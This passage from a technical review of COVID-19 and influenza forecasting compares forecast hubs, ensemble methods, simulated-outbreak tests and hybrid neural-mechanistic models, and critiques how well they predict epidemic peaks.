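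In an earlier version of the analysis, *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on forecast accuracy*, statistical models forecast deaths slightly better, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Another earlier version, *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, covered only deaths and found that transmission models ranged from better than the hub's ensemble to three times worse. Transmission models therefore differed from each other much more than the classes differed on average.

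The apparent advantage of single-country models was also not robust. In one check that did not allow for differences between individual models, the advantage was statistically significant with unusual counts included in the data (p = 0.02) but not without them (p = 0.39).

### What went with better long-range forecasts

Model structure seems to matter more at longer range. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) compared forecasts of weekly deaths, up to 20 weeks ahead, made for the US hub during the first year of the pandemic. Their supplement, *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, describes an analysis of 463,305 forecasts from 58 models.

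Rahmandad and colleagues divided transmission models into those that update their starting point from recent data and those that don't. For instance, if a model simulates 10,000 current infections but the latest data imply 14,000, the modeller can start the forecast from 14,000. They call this state-resetting.

One week ahead, no type of model beat a no-change forecast on average. From two weeks onwards, transmission models with state-resetting had the lowest average error. Transmission models without state-resetting did worse than statistical models and ensembles at short range, but better beyond about four or five weeks.

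Rahmandad and colleagues found that a third feature, projecting how people would react to the epidemic, was associated with better long-range forecasts. Most transmission models estimated past changes in contact but then kept the latest transmission rate constant. Two of the three entries with the best long-range results did not keep it constant.

A model by the independent forecaster Youyang Gu used states' reopening plans and assumed that each case would eventually infect about one other person. In IHME's later model, infectivity fell once daily deaths passed 8 per million people, or 80 deaths a day in a state of 10 million. A rule like this can produce a peak long before many people are immune, but the peak's height then depends heavily on the chosen threshold.

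The third entry, by Robert Pagano, estimated current infections from recent deaths and an assumed fatality rate, which is a simple form of state-resetting. IHME's model also included seasonal effects, and Gu's allowed for people growing tired of restrictions.

These findings are associations, and Rahmandad and colleagues do not present them as proof that any feature caused the better results. They looked closely at the top three entries after seeing the scores, and those entries differed from the rest in many ways. Model type explained only a small part of the variation in error. The forecasts, though numerous, came from only 58 models.

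The US results don't necessarily conflict with those from Europe, because the European hub collected forecasts only up to four weeks ahead. The US results are weak evidence against neural networks in particular, because only about 16% of the US entries used machine learning and the statistical group included simple regressions and fitted curves.

### Why ensembles score well but flatten peaks

Ensembles did well in both the US and Europe, mainly because different models make different mistakes. If one forecast is 20% too high and another is 20% too low, their average is right. Suppose n unbiased models each have a typical error s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is c. The typical error of their average is

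s·√(c + (1 − c)/n).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models cuts the error by 21% and averaging ten cuts it by 26%. The reduction cannot exceed 29%, however many models are averaged, because averaging cannot remove the errors they share.

In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built ensembles from different combinations of models, using forecasts for five European countries from March 2021 to March 2022. Performance usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat a no-change baseline. The researchers recommend using about four to six models.

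Choosing the models that had done best over the previous four weeks did not consistently improve forecasts. Becker and colleagues suggest that a model's past accuracy may be a poor guide to its future accuracy, which would make sense if some models work better as a wave rises and others as it falls. Mixing transmission models with statistical ones also made no clear difference, though there were few single-type ensembles to compare against.

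Adding models to a combined forecast helps little when all of them miss a change. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, all four Australian teams contributed at the same time only during the first Omicron wave, when their combined forecast did worst. That wave was probably hard to forecast with any number of models.

The US and European hubs both eventually used the median, which is less sensitive to extreme forecasts than the average. For each week and each quantile, the ensemble takes the middle value from all the models. This can flatten a peak when the models predict similar heights but different dates. In the invented example below, three models forecast the same wave of hospital admissions, but with peaks one week apart.

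| Week | Model A | Model B | Model C | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 23 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 43 |
| 3 | **100** | 70 | 40 | **70** | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | **100** | 70 | **70** | **80** |
| 5 | 40 | 70 | **100** | **70** | 70 |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 43 |
| 7 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 23 |

All three models forecast a peak of 100 new patients a week, but the median of their forecasts is a three-week plateau at 70. A hospital that prepared 70 beds would be 30 short in the peak week, whichever model was right.

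If each model is equally likely to be right, the median still has the lowest expected error. It misses by about 15 admissions a week on average, compared with 16 for model B and 21 for either A or C. Scoring forecasts by weekly error therefore favors the flattened median, even though none of the models predicts a plateau.

The ensemble's ranges may include the higher peak, but hub forecasts usually give a separate range for each week. If the range reaches 100 in weeks 3, 4 and 5, a hospital cannot tell whether to expect one busy week or three. Complete simulated epidemic curves would preserve this information, because each curve has its own peak date and height.

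### A test on 324 simulated outbreaks

Hub records cover many places but only a few large waves, so they offer limited evidence on how models would handle a different epidemic. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) simulated 324 outbreaks with Covasim, a program that tracks disease spread person by person. They varied the disease's severity, the share of people with symptoms and the time spent in certain stages of the disease. They combined these variations with four patterns of movement, including seasonal changes and sudden lockdowns.

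Researchers tested 14 models every 20 days, forecasting the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead. The transmission models ranked higher at 14 days than at 7, while models that extended recent hospital numbers ranked lower. An SEIR model with movement data had an average error of 21% at 7 days and 41% at 14. For a statistical model that used past hospital numbers, infections and movement, the error rose from 31% to 110%. A simple exponential curve had the lowest average errors, 17% and 39%, but its forecast ranges were often far too wide.

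The results also depended on the stage of the outbreak. The same statistical model did very well while infections were growing fast. The SEIR model with movement data ranked best when each case was infecting fewer than 0.5 others, which usually happens well after the peak. Giving a transmission model the true average recovery times barely improved its ranking.

Covasim is a transmission model, which may have favoured forecasting models with similar equations. Its movement patterns were also fixed in advance, so simulated people did not become more cautious as hospitals filled up. When Béchade and colleagues tested the models on 2020 COVID-19 data from five countries, the SEIR model with movement data lost its advantage over the statistical model, and both had an average error of 44% at 14 days.

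On the real data, a forecast that repeated the average of the past week had an error of 38% 14 days ahead. Only one of the 14 models beat it, a transmission model with an error of 31%. The median ensemble did better still, at 27%. In the simulations, the ensemble's errors tended to be larger when its models disagreed more, so users could treat greater disagreement as a sign that a forecast is less reliable.

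Béchade and colleagues did not include any machine-learning models or score forecasts of the date or height of the peaks. Their simulations would suit such a test because they provide hundreds of different peaks for checking the same model.

### Forecast hubs in 2026

The US hub now focuses on hospital admissions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes how teams submit forecasts each week for the current week and the next three, with 23 quantiles for each state or territory. The best individual entries include a model that extrapolates from past values, a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees, and an epidemiological model that estimates how many people each case infects. The hub scores forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which does not directly measure whether they get the peak right.

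The same study tests ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting programs and selects among them. For each past forecasting period, the researchers had ERA develop and choose a model using data available on 1 May 2025, then compared it with hub entries on the same task. Because the test was retrospective, the counts may include corrections that the hub's teams did not have when they made their forecasts. A better WIS in such a test would not show that machine-written models can predict peaks.

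The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched the RespiCast hub in 2023. The hub collects forecasts of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections (Gozzi, Gioannini and colleagues, 2026, *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*). ECDC's *Community* page lists Chronos-2, the pretrained neural forecaster, among the contributors. Its earlier success against RespiCast came from a retrospective test, but the hub now records its forecasts before the outcomes are known.

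*Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring*, a recent European study, used ten years of data on influenza-like illness and held back the last six seasons for testing. It compared the errors of transmission models with those of a no-change forecast separately over whole seasons, at the start of waves and around their peaks. Models that linked regions did better in all these periods than models that treated each region separately. The study identified the peaks afterwards and measured errors in the number of cases, so it did not test whether the models got the peak date right. Hubs could score their existing forecasts the same way and also measure the error in the peak date.

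## Models that combine transmission equations with neural networks

Hybrid models combine transmission equations, which can make a forecast peak and then decline, with a neural network, which can learn from data how transmission changes. Of the three main designs, one uses the network to estimate a rate that the equations don't specify, another penalizes the network during training for departing from the equations, and the third trains the network on epidemics simulated with the equations.

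### A network inside the equations

Dandekar and Barbastathis (2020), in *Neural Network aided quarantine control model estimation of global Covid-19 spread*, described an early hybrid in April 2020. They used SIR equations and added a quarantine rate Q, the rate at which infectious people go into isolation. With S as a share of the population, infections follow

dI/dt = (βS − γ − Q)·I.

At each step, the network takes the simulated numbers of susceptible, infected, recovered and quarantined people and outputs Q, which the equations use to calculate the numbers for the next step. The training program then compares the simulated curves with reported infections and recoveries, and adjusts β, γ and the network's weights to reduce the error. The model has only 63 adjustable numbers.

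While few people are immune, infections peak when Q reaches β − γ. If β is 0.25 per day and γ is 0.05, the peak comes when Q reaches 0.2 per day, which means infectious people go into quarantine after five days on average. A fall in β would slow infections as much as an equal rise in Q, so the fitted Q reflects everything that slowed the epidemic, including people staying at home.

The equations turn a rising Q into a peak, but the network still has to extrapolate Q. The network uses ReLU, a common type of unit, so its output continues in a straight line far outside the training data. If Q was rising at the end of the data, the predicted Q will therefore tend to keep rising, whatever the government does next.

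Dandekar and Barbastathis trained the model for Wuhan on data from 24 January to 3 March 2020 and compared its forecast with the following three weeks. Reported infections had levelled off about 30 days into the training period, so the model only had to extend a plateau. The Italian forecast was a better test. It predicted that the number of people each case infects would fall below 1 between the middle and end of April, and active infections did peak on 19 April, though daily new cases had peaked a month earlier.

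For the United States, the model predicted that infections would stop growing by 20 April, at about 600,000, if policies stayed the same. When the data ended, each case was still infecting more than one other person, so the predicted peak depended on Q continuing to rise. New cases instead plateaued, and by 2 May the country had more than 1.1 million confirmed cases.

Giving the network information about the causes of transmission could make its extrapolation less arbitrary. Ziarelli, Pagani and colleagues (2025), in *A model learning framework for inferring the dynamics of transmission rate*, did this with data on Italian influenza from 2010 to 2020. Their network takes the current transmission rate, the temperature, the humidity and a number δ that represents everything else about that season. It outputs how fast the transmission rate is changing, and SEIR equations convert the resulting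 transmission rate into weekly cases.

They trained the network on nine seasons and tested it on the tenth. For the test season, they used the first 49 days of cases to estimate δ and the starting transmission rate, left the rest of the network unchanged, and ran the model to the end of the season. They present three such tests:

| Test season | Peak timing | Peak height |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Close | Close |
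| 2017–18 | Accurate | Too low |
| 2018–19 | Almost three weeks early | Accurate |

Ziarelli and colleagues say the forecast was low because the 2017–18 peak was higher than those in the training data. The 2018–19 forecast improved when they used 98 days of cases instead of 49, but by then half of the 28-week season was over.

These tests were easier than real forecasting. The model used the weather recorded throughout the season, whereas a forecaster in December would have to predict the temperature and humidity for January and February. The training data also included seasons after the one being forecast. Temperatures follow a similar pattern every winter, so the network may have learned little more than the time of year when influenza usually peaks. That would not have helped with the first COVID-19 waves, which depended mainly on lockdowns and behaviour.

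### Equations as a penalty

A physics-informed neural network takes a date as its input and outputs the number of people in each group on that date. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

loss = average (network − data)² + λ × average (network's slope − slope required by the equations)²

The program can calculate the slope of the network's curve exactly. Suppose the network predicts that on some future day 90% of people will be susceptible and 2% infectious, with β at 0.3 and γ at 0.1 per day. Under the SIR equations, the infectious share should rise by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.34 percentage points a day. If the network's curve rises by 0.5 points a day, training reduces its slope. The weight λ sets how much this mismatch counts compared with a poor fit to the data.

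The equations shape the forecast when the penalty also covers dates that have no data yet. They make predicted infections fall once too few susceptible people remain to sustain growth. But they also need a value of the transmission rate β for those dates, and there are no observations from which to estimate it.

*MP-PINN* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by dividing the forecast into two phases with different rates. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 21 Italian regions on data from the 35 days between 5 March and 8 April 2020, then tested it on the next 97 days. The first phase covered the training period and the following 30 days, and the second covered the remaining 67 days.

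The network had no data from the second phase, so Nguyen and colleagues set limits on its rates by hand. The transmission rate could be anywhere from almost zero to twice its initial estimate, and the recovery rate could be one to three times its initial estimate. A higher recovery rate makes infections fall faster, so in setting these limits the researchers assumed that the wave would probably decline more quickly from May. They call this a strong prior, which they chose four years after the wave had ended.

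Error here is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, divided by their average. Beyond 30 days, the two-phase model had an error of 0.683, compared with 0.800 for a plain SIR model. A forecast slightly more than double the real number would have an error of 0.683, so neither model was accurate at that range.

The second phase began around 8 May, after active infections in Italy had peaked. Changing the rates then could improve the forecast of how long infections persisted, but it could do little to improve the forecast of the peak's date or height, which the study did not score. The peak forecast depended more on the first phase, in which the model also estimated how many people the wave would eventually infect. As in Fanelli and Piazza's forecast for Italy, too low an estimate would make the predicted peak too early.

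### Training on simulated epidemics

Equations can also provide training data. A modeller simulates many epidemics and trains the network on the results, which can include peaks that have not yet happened in the real outbreak. The network does not use the equations when it forecasts, so it has to match recent counts to the simulated course the outbreak is following. It will fail if people's behaviour changes in a way the simulations did not include.

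Some studies use simulation only to fill the gaps between daily counts. In *A data augmentation strategy for deep neural networks*, Awais, Ali and colleagues (2025) fitted an SIR-type model to infections in Italy and Spain in spring 2020. They estimated β and γ from the days before lockdown, then multiplied β by a contact factor H that could change every day. For each day, they chose the H between 0 and 1 that brought the model closest to the next day's count. In Italy, where β was 0.31 and γ was 0.033, a rise from 1,000 to 1,050 infections in a day would give an H of (0.05 + 0.033)/0.31, or about 0.27.

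The fitted transmission model follows the reported curve almost exactly. Solving it in small time steps gives the network more points to learn from, but those points add no independent evidence about what will happen after the last reported count.

*Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting* (Dimarco, Ferrarese and Pareschi, 2025) extends this method to the second wave in Lombardy. Its simulator adds people without symptoms and uses five possible values for the recovery rate. The paper compares a physics-informed network with an autoregressive network, which predicts the next day's infections from the previous five days and uses its own predictions as inputs for later days.

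In the test that included the peak, both networks trained on simulated data for 21 October to 19 November 2020 and forecast the period from 20 November to 3 January. The physics-informed network reproduced the peak and the general shape of the wave better than the autoregressive network, which was more accurate in a separate ten-day test in January. The peak result appears only as a plot, without numerical errors for the peak's date or height.

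It is also unclear how much information about the later course of the wave went into the physics-informed network. Dimarco and colleagues fitted the contact factor to data up to 18 January 2021, long after the peak, though they state that they trained the networks only on data from the training period. The equation penalty needs a contact factor for every day it covers. If the penalty stopped on 19 November, the equations did not directly constrain the forecast. If it continued into the test period, it must have used either contact factors fitted to later data or some assumption about future contact. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the network could have predicted the peak in November.

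### When only infections are observed

Hybrids also have to estimate the sizes of groups that nobody counts, which creates the same kind of ambiguity as an unknown reporting rate. Suppose γ is 0.2 per day. Infections grow by 10% a day if β is 0.5 and 60% of people are susceptible, but also if β is 0.3 and everyone is susceptible. If the rates stay constant, the epidemic peaks after another 20% of the population has been infected in the first case and after 33% in the second.

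*How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, by Su, Cui and colleagues, shows how several designs fail for this reason. They first tested neural differential equations, in which a network learns how fast each group changes. Trained on the first 20% of a simulated SIR epidemic, the model forecast the rest well when it had data on all three groups. When trained on only infection data, it still fitted infections, but its estimates of the other groups drifted and its long-range forecast got worse.

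They then trained the model to run both forwards and backwards in time. This made training more stable but added no information about the hidden groups. An equation penalty worked reasonably well for simulated SIR data, even when only infections were observed. It failed badly for SIRS data, in which recovered people can become susceptible again, because the model also had to estimate how fast immunity was fading.

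The last design fed the infection curve into the network as a continuous input. It could track a simulated SIRS epidemic with constant rates but not influenza-like illness over several seasons, where transmission varies with the time of year.

Su and colleagues built their own model, EpiNode, to use patterns at different speeds. It works in five steps:

1. A signal-processing method splits the infection curve into a slow trend, a seasonal pattern and faster fluctuations.
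2. Each of these signals drives a separate neural differential equation, with earlier values of the signal as optional extra inputs.
3. Another network combines the results into rates of transmission, recovery and immunity loss, each kept within a range set for the disease.
4. SIRS equations use the rates to calculate the next number of infections.
5. Training compares this number with the data and adjusts the networks, giving more weight to the last part of the training period.

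The SIRS equations limit how infections can change from one step to the next, and the preset ranges rule out extreme rates. To forecast, the model still needs the three signals to continue beyond the data.

The printed algorithm splits the whole series into signals, including the part after the training cut-off, and uses those signals throughout the forecast. If the tests ran this way, EpiNode's forecasts used information about the peak they were meant to predict. The text describes forecasting beyond the observation window, so the printed algorithm may just be imprecise, but the results below depend on how the tests were run.

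### Low average error, wrong peak

The table shows the errors of EpiNode and four other models. Timing errors are in time steps, which are weeks for influenza, and negative values mean the predicted peak came too early. The numbers in brackets show how much the error varied between training runs. EINN is a physics-informed network, tested here with two sets of equations.

| Model | Timing: simulated, changing rates | Timing: simulated, with an exposed stage | Timing: influenza | Height: influenza |
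|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | **0** (0.5) | −33 (4.8) | 3 (12.3) | −0.038 |
| EINN with SIRS equations | 1 (1.7) | −52 (49.3) | −14 (8.9) | −0.063 |
| EINN with exposed stage and deaths | 118 (43.6) | −30 (14.1) | 3 (12.9) | **−0.018** |
| Latent neural differential equation | 3 (1.7) | 29 (29.7) | 28 (16.7) | −0.059 |
| EpiNode | 2 (0.7) | **−7** (9.5) | **0** (0.7) | **−0.018** |

Su and colleagues label these figures as root mean squared errors, but some are negative, which such errors cannot be. They appear to be average errors, in which early and late misses cancel out. The LSTM's average error of three weeks for influenza therefore understates its typical miss, which was about 13 weeks given the spread of 12.3 weeks between runs. EpiNode's errors varied much less between runs.

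On the simulated data with changing rates, the LSTM predicted the date of the peak correctly, but its error in the peak's height was more than three times EpiNode's. EpiNode has an advantage here because its SIRS equations match the process that generated the data. When the simulated disease also had an exposed stage, which EpiNode's equations lack, EpiNode predicted the peak seven steps early on average, though this was still the smallest timing error of the nine models tested.

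The influenza data cover ten US regions from July 2022 to July 2025. The first 70% of the period, used for training, included two winters, and the test covered the third. All nine models underestimated the height of the peak. EpiNode did well in regions with regular seasons, such as the Southeast, but underestimated the surge in the Pacific Northwest, where the size of the peak changed abruptly. The comparison did not include a simple seasonal forecast that repeated the date of an earlier winter's peak, so it is hard to know how much skill a timing error of zero represents.

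The study's peak tables contain no COVID-19 data. An earlier version included a US survey of COVID-like symptoms from July to November 2021 and reported that EpiNode had the lowest average error. Those months covered the Delta wave, which the earlier version wrongly calls the first wave.

A model can have a competitive average error and still miss the peak, partly because a small error in the growth rate builds up over time. For example, a forecast of a bell-shaped wave with a standard deviation of 20 days might start 30 days before the peak with the right number of infections. If its growth rate is always one percentage point a day too high, its average error over the first two weeks is only about 8%, but its predicted peak is four days late and 38% too high.

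Changing the error measure used in training can also improve a model's fit to peak height, without any change to the model itself. Ziarelli and colleagues first trained their influenza model on relative errors, which give the same weight to a miss of 10 cases in a week with 100 as to a miss of 1,000 in a week with 10,000. The model captured when waves started and ended but often got the height of the peak wrong. They then trained it on squared errors, which count the larger miss 10,000 times as much, and the fitted peaks improved.

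### Equations, network or extra data?

Researchers can test why a hybrid does well with an ablation, which removes one part and leaves the rest unchanged. Su and colleagues varied how EpiNode uses the infection curve. On four of five datasets, splitting the curve into three signals gave a lower average error than using one or two. Three separate neural equations also did better than one. But every version kept the SIRS equations, so these tests cannot measure how much those equations contribute. If the signals included later data, the gain from splitting the curve could be misleading.

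The January test in Lombardy gives more direct evidence about extra data. Dimarco and colleagues trained each network once on the real counts and once on simulated data, then forecast 9 to 18 January 2021. These are the largest errors in the number of infected people, as a share of the population:

| | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive network | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Physics-informed network | 0.12% | 0.10% |

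The autoregressive network has no equations in its loss, so its improvement came from the simulated training data. In a version with age groups, simulated data helped this network in every group except people over 75. Part of the gain may come from smoothing, and part from later information, because the researchers fitted each day's contact factor to a window that ran four days ahead. The simulated data for 8 January could therefore reflect counts up to 12 January.

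Adding a neural network to the equations seems to help most with short-range forecasts. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a physics-informed network with constant rates had an error of 0.197 over the first 30 days, compared with 0.346 for the plain SIR model. The plain model often fitted the latest counts less closely than the network did, and fitted them poorly, so its forecasts could start from the wrong level. A fair test would compare the physics-informed network with an SIR model whose starting point is reset to match recent data, as in the state-resetting models that Rahmandad and colleagues studied.

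Even where a neural network is useful, another flexible method may work better. *Are Statistical Methods Obsolete in the Era of Deep Learning?* (Wu, Yang and Kou, 2026) compares a physics-informed neural network with a statistical method, MAGI, using the same SEIR equations and noisy simulated data. MAGI represents each curve as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and requires it to follow the equations. The two methods performed about equally well when all four groups were observed, but MAGI was clearly better when data for some groups were missing.

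Real outbreaks resemble the second case, since nobody counts susceptible or exposed people directly. Wu and colleagues also found that statistical methods can be much better at predicting beyond the data. Both methods had the correct equations, so the difference came from how they represented the curves and balanced the equations against the data. Real forecasters know neither the correct equations nor the future transmission rate.

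A network can also estimate past transmission well without improving a forecast that keeps the latest rate constant. This may be why Satwani and Mishra's hybrid with a learned transmission rate did hardly any better than their plain SEIR model.
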